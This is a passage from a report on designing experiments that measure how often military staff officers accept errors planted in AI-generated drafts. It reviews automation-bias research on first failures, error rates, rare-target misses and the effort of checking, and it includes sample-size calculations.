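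A trust questionnaire would therefore have suggested that the effect of the failure was wearing off, although the students' behaviour had hardly changed. According to a presentation published by the US National Academies, trust in an automated system is often only weakly related to its use. People will use a system they distrust if they are overloaded or a supervisor requires it, as is often the case in staff work.

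Time may matter more when nobody is prompting the user to look. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had participants monitor an automated system that failed once in a 30-minute session. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This held for a simple task and for a complex task done alongside others, but timing made no difference when participants did the complex task on its own.

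Either way, the failure was the participant's first, so the decline must come from something that changes over half an hour, possibly growing trust, tiredness or boredom. In the Berlin simulation, an alarm prompted the student to look at each faulty diagnosis, and short breaks separated the blocks, which may be why a longer session did no harm there. A logistics officer who has to sign a finished estimate is closer to the Berlin students, while one who monitors a running feed of fuel states overnight is closer to Molloy and Parasuraman's participants.

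### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) write in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that earlier studies comparing wrong advice with missing advice had often let participants expect one kind of failure more than the other. To avoid this, they made both kinds of failure a surprise. Their participants ran a process-control simulation with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer, depending on the group. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

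Wrong advice and missing advice both made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased the workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice, which mainly slowed diagnosis. This may be because people who receive no advice realise they have to work out the answer, while people who receive a wrong answer have nothing to prompt them to do so. Wickens and colleagues recommended that aids indicate when their advice is less certain, so that users have a reason to check.

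Omissions can still be harmful despite their result. Users can see when an aid disappears, but a summary that leaves out a closed bridge looks complete. The omissions in Bahner and colleagues' study were also invisible to users, and 80% of the students for whom the aid had worked perfectly until then did not react in time to the first missing alarm.

### Failures met in training

If one failure makes people more careful, instructors could arrange for it to happen in training. Bahner and colleagues tried this with about half of their students. In that group's practice session, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that the students knew about the misses. The other students heard that failures could happen but did not experience one in practice.

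During the test, the students who had met two failures in an hour of practice checked the instruments more often while nothing seemed to be wrong, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the other group. Only 18% of them missed the first fault that the aid failed to announce, compared with 80% of the other group.

The benefit did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the fourteenth and last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and about 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then every student had encountered at least two missing alarms and had learned to watch for them, but most did not conclude that the aid's diagnoses might also be wrong. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier Berlin study with the opposite set-up, in which wrong diagnoses in training led students to check diagnoses more carefully but not to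 monitor the system more closely between alarms.

If people learn about one kind of failure at a time, a study that plants a false unit location, a wrong fuel total, an invented doctrine reference and then a missing obstacle in a staff product may be presenting four first failures, even if it treats the last three as later errors. The Berlin students judged two clearly separate functions, an alarm and a diagnosis, and nobody has shown that officers divide a written draft in the same way. An experimenter can test whether they do by planting two errors of the same kind for some officers and two of different kinds for others.

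In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from earlier research that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that both experts and novices show it. The later Berlin experiment suggests that experiencing an aid's failure directly can at least reduce the bias, though two of the 44 students who had that experience still followed the final wrong diagnosis.

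### When the first failure is no worse than later ones

Some results show little or no first-failure effect. In the Berlin experiment, after 20 correct diagnoses from the aid, three of 22 students followed its first wrong diagnosis and two of 22 followed its second. Nearly all the overall difference came from the groups that had received only five correct diagnoses. With numbers this small, chance could produce the pattern. Students in the longer session had also had more practice at diagnosing faults, which may have helped them catch the first error.

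In other cases, the error that researchers count as the first is not the participant's first. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students who had already met failures in training overlooked 18% of the missing alarms both times. Serving officers may also have seen an aid fail before they take part. An officer who has caught a chatbot inventing a regulation has already been through a first failure, at least with chatbots, so researchers should ask about such experiences before the session.

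A first failure may also have no effect when the aid is openly imperfect, because the user never comes to believe that it is always right. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, gave participants a reliable but imperfect aid for judging lengths quickly. Some participants saw it fail early, during training, but this did not change how they used it. In every condition, participants seemed to base each decision on either the aid or their own eyes, and to alternate between the two. The task demanded speed, so they may have had no time to consult both even if the failures had made them want to.

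The effect of a first failure also depends on whether the participant learns of it. In the spacecraft simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so a student who followed a bad diagnosis soon found out. An officer who signs for a wrong total of 69,000 litres finds out only if someone tells her. If nobody does, the next wrong total is effectively another first failure, and a study could find the same acceptance rate for all five errors because the officers had no chance to learn from the earlier ones. Researchers should therefore record whether each participant noticed the earlier errors, and decide before the study whether to reveal them.

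### Early and late errors

People may stop relying on a mostly accurate aid if it fails early. In *When Algorithms Err*, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023) ran two experiments on how people use an algorithm's predictions after it makes a substantial error. An error soon after people started using the algorithm reduced their reliance on it considerably and for a long time, while a late error had a smaller, short-lived effect. When users had more control over how they used the predictions, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference.

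The Berlin trust ratings are consistent with the first of these findings, since students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one early failure. But Kim, Yang and Zhang measured the risk that people reject good predictions, while the Berlin team measured the risk that they accept bad ones. A planted-error study therefore needs items without planted errors after the first failure, to show whether officers have learned to check the aid's output or only to distrust it.

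Experiments with AI advice often have no period of correct advice before the first error. At West Point, a cadet's first piece of advice was as likely to be wrong as right. The 8.3% rate there comes from people who had little reason to trust the adviser, and cadets who had worked with a dependable one for a month might do worse. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did see a run of correct suggestions first, so that study could report a separate rate for the first wrong mammogram suggestion, which an average over all 12 wrong suggestions hides.

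### One first failure per person

A person can meet an aid's first failure only once, so a study has exactly as many first-failure observations as participants, no matter how many hours each one works. If 12 of 30 officers accept the first error, the best estimate of the rate is 40%. For small samples, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable 95% range:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

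Here p is the observed rate (0.40), n is the number of people (30) and z is 1.96. The result is a range from about 25% to 58%. A commander who saw only the 40% would not know that the share of officers who accept the error could plausibly be as low as one in four or higher than half.

The direct remedy is to recruit more people, but precision improves slowly:

| Officers | Number who accept the first error | 95% interval |
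|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 25% to 58% |
| 60 | 24 | 29% to 53% |
| 120 | 48 | 32% to 49% |
| 240 | 96 | 34% to 46% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many officers. Estimates from small groups can vary widely. Reichenbach and colleagues reported that the share of participants who followed the first wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75% across the Berlin experiments, which all used versions of the same spacecraft simulation. Differences in training and in the aid probably account for part of that range, but several of the experiments had only a couple of dozen participants each.

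Adding officers makes the estimate of the first-failure rate more precise, but the study needs a comparison to show whether that rate is worse than the rate at later errors. Testing the same officers on the first error and a later one requires fewer people, because each officer serves as her own control. The later error, though, comes after more practice and fatigue, and it may be easier to spot. Rotating the errors, so that some officers see the wrong fuel total first and others the wrong unit location, controls for the difference in difficulty but not for practice and fatigue.

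A between-groups design like the Berlin one avoids both problems but needs a larger sample. Every officer sees the same critical error at the same point in the session, and a randomly chosen half have already seen the aid fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 40% and 20%, a study needs about 80 officers in each group, and few headquarters could spare 160. The Berlin experiment had 44 students in each group. If the true rates were 20% and 5%, it would detect the difference only about six times in ten.

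Analyzing first and later errors separately requires no extra participants. In the example of 30 officers and five errors each, the researchers would report 12 of 30 for the first error and 18 of 120 for the rest. With a correlation of 0.4 between one officer's answers, the 120 later answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, which gives an interval of 8% to 27% around the 15%. The researchers have to commit to this split before they see the data, because afterward they could easily find some error in the series that participants handled badly and invent an explanation for it.

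An experimenter who can recruit only 30 officers should choose which of the two rates to measure. To learn how a staff will cope once it knows the aid makes mistakes, the experimenter can put an error of each kind in the practice session, explain it, and score only the errors that come afterwards. To learn what a trusted aid's first mistake would do to a plan, the experimenter must keep the practice session free of errors and score only the first planted error each officer meets.

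## How does the error rate change what is measured?

The aids in most published experiments make far more mistakes than a headquarters would tolerate. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the West Point researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right. A tool that a staff wanted to keep might be wrong once in 1,000 outputs. Planting errors at a realistic rate leaves an experimenter with almost no responses to score, but planting many teaches participants to distrust the aid.

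Suppose an officer checks 20 claims an hour and one claim in 1,000 is wrong. She will meet an error about once every 50 hours. In a two-hour session, 100 officers would together check 4,000 claims and meet about four errors. If they accept two of the four, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from 15% to 85%.

Raising the error rate helps less than it seems to, because an officer's answers resemble each other. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.4 between them, as in the earlier examples.

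| Error rate | Errors per officer in 40 claims | Errors met by 100 officers | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 40 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 20 | 2 | 200 | 143 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 400 | 182 |
| 1 in 5 | 8 | 800 | 211 |

Planting eight errors per officer instead of one only about doubles the information. An experimenter therefore loses little precision by staying near the lower end of the table, although no feasible session can have an error rate as low as one in 1,000.

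The error rate also affects how much checking is worthwhile. If each check takes two minutes, an officer who checks every claim finds an error about every ten minutes when one claim in five is wrong, but only about every 33 hours when one in 1,000 is. She may sensibly check everything in the first case and hardly anything in the second. An acceptance rate measured with errors in one claim in five therefore reflects how an officer behaves when she has good reason to check.

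### Steady and varying reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a low or a high level, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine alternated.

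*What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera that describes this research as showing more errors with "constantly highly accurate" automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The West Point researchers infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That may be true, but the 1993 experiment is weak support for it, because it compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and its constant condition included a routine with low reliability. Planting six errors in the first hour of a session and none in the second may therefore lead to more careful checking than spreading the six evenly.

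When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Most planted-error studies would resemble that condition if they gave officers only a draft to check in a quiet room. Adding a second task, such as answering a stream of radio messages, would make the study more like a working headquarters and any effect of the error rate easier to detect.

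### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for the reliability below which people do better with no aid. They took 35 comparisons from 16 experiments and gave most of them a score of −1 if the aid made performance significantly worse, 0 if it made no significant difference and 1 if it made performance significantly better. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%.

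Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to show more air traffic controllers the warnings from its conflict-prediction software. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which express a difference relative to the spread of the results, and dropped studies that did not compare each aid directly with no aid. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they obtained:

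effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect was zero at a reliability of 65%, close to the original threshold. But the 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between comparisons. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm. Both came from one research group and used similar tasks, and without them the data contain no crossover point. Aids of similar reliability also had opposite effects. One that was 67% reliable helped people greatly in a visual search task (effect sizes of about 3), while one that was 60% reliable and gave many false warnings did great harm in a flight simulation (about −2.3).

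The original 70% is best read as a rough average over different kinds of task. Both analyses included only experiments whose participants had met the aid's errors in training or at least knew that it was imperfect, so neither can measure the first-failure effect. Both also measure overall performance, which can hide how people handle an aid's errors. Rein and colleagues estimated from incomplete figures that Skitka's aid, which was 88% reliable, made no difference to overall performance, yet the students followed most of its wrong directives.

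*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people depend on an aid less as it becomes less reliable, but that below a reliability of about 75% they may keep using it even when they would do better to ignore it. A high error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that participants will distrust the aid as much as they should.

When Rein and colleagues compared the conflict-prediction software with their threshold, its reliability depended on whether they counted the pairs of aircraft that it had correctly ignored. It was above 72% if they counted all of these pairs and below 39% if they counted none. The error rate of a staff draft also depends on which claims are counted. If a draft contains 30 claims, 20 of which only repeat unit names and dates from the commander's order, and three of the other ten are wrong, its error rate is 10% over all claims and 30% over the ten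 that people would think to check. Researchers should say which rate they mean, since officers probably form their opinion of the aid from the harder claims.

### Why people miss rare things

An officer who checks a mostly correct draft is searching for rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people become much less accurate when the target is rare, such as a knife in luggage or a tumour in a mammogram. This is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

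People might miss more targets because they have become worse at telling them from everything else, which would lower d′, or less willing to report them, which would raise c. The false alarm rate helps to separate these two explanations. In the invented figures below, the first row shows officers who meet errors often, and each of the other rows shows a possible result of errors becoming rare.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
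|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are common | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Officers become less willing to object | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Officers become less able to tell right from wrong | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Officers approve 40% of the claims unread | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The best evidence on visual search suggests that making targets rare mainly changes people's willingness to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero). Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies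 reported larger shifts, which suggests that the 1.8 is somewhat too high, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. These two problems probably don't account for the whole shift.

The results of attempts to counter the effect fit this account. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers in one project tried seven remedies, and only one raised the detection of rare targets. That remedy was short bursts in which targets were frequent and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. False alarms rose too, as expected if the bursts simply made people more willing to report a target.

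The evidence from a real clinic is less clear. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mammogram readers found cancers in a laboratory set where half of the cases had one, but missed the same cancers when they appeared in about 1% of cases during what the readers took to be normal work. The false positive rate was lower at the lower prevalence, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't rule out some loss of ability. The setting changed along with the prevalence, although the researchers argued that readers should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have reduced misses.

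*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on tracking the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%. The last row of the table shows why this explanation is hard to separate from the others. An officer who drifts off and approves claims unread catches fewer errors and also raises fewer false alarms, so the formulas show a bit of both changes even though she judges the claims she does read as well as before. The remedy would also be different, since telling her to speak up more readily would not help her catch errors in paragraphs she hasn't read.

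The shift may be smaller in staff work than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when participants received feedback after every answer, and an officer who signs an estimate seldom learns which of its claims were right. Participants in the visual search experiments also had to answer yes or no for each image. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* suggests that people may shift their standard less when they look through a continuous stream without having to decide at every step, which is closer to how someone reads a document.

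In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses. As one category becomes rarer, people begin to put borderline cases into it, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. An officer who has found nothing wrong for an hour might start to report rounded figures as errors, which would raise the false alarm rate.

### Rare targets and AI advice

Several researchers have repeated the search for rare cancers with software that marks suspicious areas on the image. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes earlier findings that correct marks improve readers' performance and incorrect ones worsen it. In her second experiment, people who searched the image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw both at once, and raised no more false alarms. This suggests they were better at telling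 cancers from normal tissue, because a greater willingness to report cancer would normally have increased false alarms too. Few people chose to see the marks when given the choice.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* adds that correct marks reduce the prevalence effect, and treats over-reliance on the software as the drawback. Cancers are rare in these experiments, but participants may often encounter the software's mistakes, because it can mark healthy tissue on many images. In a planted-error study, by contrast, the aid's wrong outputs are rare.

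The closest evidence on how an aid's error rate changes people's behaviour is a meta-analysis in Schuler (2024), *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people respond to imperfect alarms. Schuler related people's behaviour to the share of alarms that were correct and the share of silences that were correct. As the aid became more accurate, people more often acted on it blindly and less often used other information to verify it. If his fitted slopes relate one percentage to another, as they appear to, a ten-point improvement in the accuracy of alarms went with about five points less checking, and the same improvement in the accuracy of silences went with about nine points less. The difference between the two slopes was not quite significant. People who check less have less evidence to judge by, so they would catch fewer errors even if their judgement and willingness to object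 stayed the same.

### False alerts and missed events

Two aids with the same error rate can make different mistakes. One might warn of things that aren't there, while the other fails to warn of real ones. The first mistake is usually called a false alarm, but "false alert" avoids confusion with the false alarm rate, which measures how often participants themselves object by mistake.

A single reliability figure can hide how often an aid misses events and gives false alerts. In one of the studies that Rein and colleagues included, the aid was correct 95% of the time, but it caught only 40% of the events it was meant to catch, and only 40% of its alerts were genuine. Its reliability was high because events were rare and it usually gave no alert.

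Operators respond differently to false alerts and misses. Researchers call acting on an aid's alerts compliance, and trusting its silence reliance. False alerts mainly reduce compliance, as when people ignore a car alarm, and misses mainly reduce reliance. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) set out to show this with people who flew a simulated drone while they searched for targets and monitored its systems. One objection was that a false alert is more noticeable than a silence, so Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made both mistakes equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid prone either to false alerts or to misses. Trust fell by a similar amount with both, but compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the aid prone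 to false alerts.

A trust questionnaire would have shown no difference between the two groups, although they used the aid in opposite ways. Suppose the draft in a staff study lists the closed bridges on a supply route. If every planted error is an open bridge listed as closed, officers will learn to double-check the listed bridges but may still assume that an unlisted bridge is open. The study would then report that they had become careful, but they could still send a convoy to a closed bridge that a real aid had left off its list.

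It is less certain which mix does more damage. Rein and colleagues list effect sizes for two drone and flight studies that tested both kinds of aid at equal reliability, with two comparisons for each kind. Negative values mean people did worse than with no aid.

| | Aid prone to false alerts | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drone simulation, 64% reliable | −0.78 and −0.42 | −0.43 and −0.68 |
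| Flight simulation, 60% reliable | −2.23 and −2.37 | −1.01 and 0.37 |

In the first study, the two kinds of error were about equally harmful. In the second, where the aid gave a false alert in 80% of the cases in which nothing was wrong, false alerts did much more harm. Across all 12 studies, Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between performance and either the share of events an aid caught or the share of its alerts that were genuine.

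An aid's mistakes can also affect how people use other aids. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones at once, and one drone's low reliability reduced their trust in, and use of, the other, which never failed. Bahner's students showed almost the reverse, since those who had learned to watch for missing alarms still followed a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps people generalise between two machines of the same type more easily than between two functions of one machine. Until someone tests this on documents, an experimenter who plants errors in the fuel paragraph can't assume that officers will treat the paragraph on unit locations as they would if the fuel paragraph had no planted errors.

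### Designs that vary the rate

The most direct way to study the effect of the error rate is to give each group an aid with a different rate. Schuler had five groups of 25 people look for threats in images while performing a tracking task, and gave each group an aid of different accuracy. Participants were told after each answer whether the aid had been right. They adjusted their behaviour as they learned this, and even accepted some loss of accuracy on the threats to attend to the tracking. Without such feedback, officers may never notice whether they are in the 5% group or the 10% group, and the groups' results might be alike for that reason alone. One solution is to tell them the aid's track record. Schuler's participants who had this information adjusted slightly faster.

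A long run of correct outputs before the first error imitates a dependable aid, but a session is too short for the run to be strong evidence of dependability. An aid with an error rate of 7% would still produce 40 correct claims in a row about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate as high as one in 1,000 with the same confidence, an officer would have to see about 3,000 correct claims, which would take 150 hours of work. Her trust in the tool when she meets the first error will therefore come mostly from what she has heard about it and from similar tools she has used. Because each person meets only one error, the experiment also can't separate the effect of a low error rate from the effect of a first failure.

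Planting errors in only some documents keeps most of the material clean. If an officer reviews eight short drafts of five claims each, and two of the drafts contain one error each, then 5% of the claims and 25% of the drafts are wrong. Nobody has established which figure would shape her behaviour. If she judges the tool by the draft, it fails one time in four. The design is realistic where mistakes cluster, for example because one source document was out of date.

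Researchers can also treat the error rate as a variable and fit a curve to the results. Every officer's data then contribute to one estimate, so researchers don't need a full-sized group at each rate. Suppose that officers accept 20% of planted errors when one claim in five is wrong, 30% at one in ten and 40% at one in 20. Acceptance rises by ten points each time the error rate halves. If that continues, officers will accept about 96% of errors at one in 1,000. But a straight line plotted against the error rate also passes within about two points of all three results, and it predicts 45%. With 100 answers per group, each result has a margin of about ten points either way, so researchers cannot tell from these data which curve is right.

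### Extrapolating to rarer errors

Research on visual search suggests that a linear trend may not hold at very low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in willingness grew roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence, at about 0.054 standard deviations per percentage point. At that rate, a fall from 1% to 0.1% would hardly matter, because it adds less than one point to the difference. But most of their data lay between 2% and 5%, with very little below 1%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches to study much lower rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reported that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to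 recognise, but that would have to explain a gap of 65 percentage points.

The direction of the effect is therefore safer to extrapolate than its size. If officers accept 40% of the planted errors when one output in 20 is wrong, the same officers would probably accept at least 40% when one in 1,000 is wrong, provided that the errors, the time pressure and the other work are the same. This is not certain, because Manzey's students were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five.

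Some important behaviour can be measured at the realistic error rate, without extrapolation. The 100 officers who saw only four errors also read 3,996 correct claims, which is enough to estimate how often they object to a correct claim, how often they open an annex and how long they spend there. A second group, given more errors, can be used to estimate the chance that an officer who opens the right annex notices the mistake. If officers at the realistic rate open the fuel annex for 30% of totals, and officers in the second group catch 80% of the wrong totals they look up, the estimated detection rate at the realistic rate is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%.

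The 24% estimate assumes that officers read the annex as attentively when errors are rare as when they are common. There is reason to doubt this, because the Berlin logs show that most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

A low error rate may still be preferable even if officers accept most of the errors that remain. If one claim in five is wrong and officers accept 20% of the errors, 40 wrong claims in every 1,000 get through. If one claim in 1,000 is wrong and officers accept 96% of the errors, about one gets through. A commander would gladly accept the second case for most paragraphs of an estimate, but perhaps not for the coordinates of a strike, where one wrong claim in 1,000 may be too many and the officer's check is the last safeguard.

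## Which errors do people miss?

Two studies that plant errors at the same rate can report very different detection rates if one uses errors that are easier to see. Several things affect how easy an error is to see, so an experimenter who wants to know why officers missed one has to vary them separately. The table below does this for the fuel estimate in which 40 vehicles need 96,000 litres and ten tankers.

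| What the experimenter varies | Easier to notice | Harder to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the discrepancy | The draft gives 9,600 litres and one tanker | The draft gives 86,000 litres and nine tankers |
| Conflict with what the reader knows | She has just read that a similar advance took 95,000 litres | She has never seen a fuel total for a battalion |
| Effort needed to check | One annex states the total | Three annexes hold the fuel rate, the number of vehicles and the running time |
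| Position in the text | Second page | Twelfth page |
| Fluency of the surrounding prose | Clumsy and repetitive | Polished staff prose |

A total of 9,600 litres is far from the correct one, but only an officer with some idea of the correct total can notice that. To separate the effect of an error's size from that of the officer's knowledge, an experimenter could give half of the officers the report on the similar advance, then split each half between the 9,600 and the 86,000 versions. If 9,600 stands out only to officers who read the report, an infantry officer may miss an error that seems obvious to the logistician who wrote it.

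An experimenter can vary the position of an error without moving any paragraphs by planting one error on page two for half of the officers and a different one on page twelve for the rest. This requires a pilot beforehand to establish that the two errors are equally hard to spot when people read each paragraph on its own.

Fluency probably matters because people use bad writing as a clue to errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users of language models, and 58% of those who had met invented output said they recognised it mainly by its poor content quality. That figure covers only the inventions users noticed, so it leaves out any written well enough to go unnoticed. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake polish for reliability, which is plausible but isn't an experimental result. An experiment could put the same wrong total in a polished draft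 and a clumsy one, and include an error-free version of each to show whether bad prose only makes officers more suspicious.

### Too easy and too hard

Suppose a staff college wants to compare two training courses. The invented figures below show the share of officers who catch each error afterwards.

| Planted error | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 litres | 98% | 97% |
| 69,000 litres | 70% | 45% |
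| 69,000 litres, with the fuel rate missing from the annex | 4% | 3% |

Researchers who used only the 9,600 error would conclude that both groups were careful, and those who used only the last error would conclude that nobody checks anything. Only the middle row shows that course A worked better. Both problems have appeared in military studies. The Australian trainees were right about passers-by so often that wrong labels could do little harm, and in the harder rounds of the West Point experiment, participants could not see a feature they needed.

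To find errors in the middle range, the experimenter first gives a pilot group the source papers without the draft and counts how many people reach the right total. If few do, the error is unsuitable. If most do, the error is still usable because the papers contain enough to expose it. In the Berlin spacecraft simulation, almost every student working without the aid identified the fault on which the aid misled 43% of the students who had it.

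A different pilot group then reviews the draft. An item might be usable if at least 80% of the unaided group solves it and between 30% and 70% of the reviewing group catches the error, so that the catch rate can rise with a remedy or fall under time pressure. These cut-offs are a rule of thumb. If 14 of 20 pilot officers catch an error, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 48% to 85%, so a pilot this small can sort errors into easy, medium and hard but can't rank them.

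Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tried out their 30 questions on science, logic and probability on 90 students. The average score was 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The share of students who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88% across questions. Questions this hard suit the researchers' experiment on persuasion, but they would be a poor choice for a study of how well people check answers, because most participants would have no grounds for rejecting a wrong one.

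Calibration also limits what the final detection rate can show. If the experimenter keeps only errors that about half of the officers in the pilot study caught, about half of the officers in the main study will probably catch them too. That 50% reflects the selection and is almost no evidence of how vigilant officers are. Differences between groups that receive the same errors are still informative.

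Planted errors need a pilot test because their author can misjudge how hard they are to catch. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) graded planted errors as obvious, moderate or subtle and had language models look for them. The models flagged 87.5% of the obvious errors, 76.7% of the moderate ones and 81.6% of the subtle ones, so the subtle errors were easier for them to catch than the moderate ones. People may well respond differently from models, but the designers of a military study could misjudge difficulty in the same way.

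Very subtle errors also make the answer key less reliable. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) sorted numerical errors in financial text into three levels, and the third covered claims that the text only implied. Human labellers agreed on that level with a kappa of 0.451, about the same as the planners who marked *MA-Bench*. An officer who misses an error of this kind may have made the same judgement as one of the labellers.

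### Obvious errors and trust in the aid

Easy errors also have the drawback of changing how people treat the rest of the aid's output. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for the other. In the second, it made mistakes, including false alerts, either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed it most.

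They may have judged the aid as they would a colleague, since a person who overlooks an obvious target will probably overlook a hidden one. A machine's errors don't have to follow this pattern. The language model that Price and colleagues tested gave users sensible tactical advice but also placed a building's entrance on the side facing the water.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found a similar loss of trust when students used an aid to decide whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. Students who received this explanation trusted and used the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Reichenbach and colleagues likewise found that an aid's failures affected trust more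 than its correct recommendations did.

If a planted-error study starts with an obvious error, such as a brigade placed in the middle of a lake, that error may change how officers judge the tool's later claims. They may catch more of the later errors and also reject more correct claims. It is safer to put obvious errors at the end of the session or give them to a separate group.

The same findings suggest that if a new version of a tool stops making silly mistakes but still makes subtle ones, officers will probably trust it more and check it less. Nobody seems to have tested this on staff drafts.

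### The effort of checking

Researchers had generally expected automation bias only among people doing several things at once. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera found it in health-care studies whose participants had a single task. They proposed that verification complexity, the difficulty of checking an aid's output, can be high enough in a single check to discourage people from making it. An officer whose only task is to read a draft may therefore still miss errors if the evidence is spread over three annexes.

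Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that studies often merge. Scepticism is recognising that an output may be wrong, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. An officer who suspects that 69,000 litres is too low may open the annex, read the wrong row and sign anyway. She was sceptical, but her check failed. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Most of them therefore could not distinguish a participant who never doubted a wrong answer from one who doubted it and checked badly.

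The review also found that people tended to rely less on wrong answers when the AI cited a source, while an explanation without a source could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues think a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study it improved error detection in three tasks.

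The effort of checking could determine which errors people miss, as well as how many. Suppose a draft contains ten unit locations, ten logistics figures, five doctrine references and a summary of an engineers' report. Checking takes one minute per location, two per figure, three per reference and five for the report, or 50 minutes in total. An officer who has half an hour and starts with the quickest checks will finish the locations and figures but not reach the references or the report. She might detect nearly all the wrong locations but miss that the summary left out a bridge, and the order would repeat the omission. She could do better by starting with the claims that would do most damage if they were wrong, but she would have to know which ones those were.

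### Wrong answers from language models

Experiments outside the military have planted errors in the output of real language models. One of them, reported in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), produced a widely repeated figure. People accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

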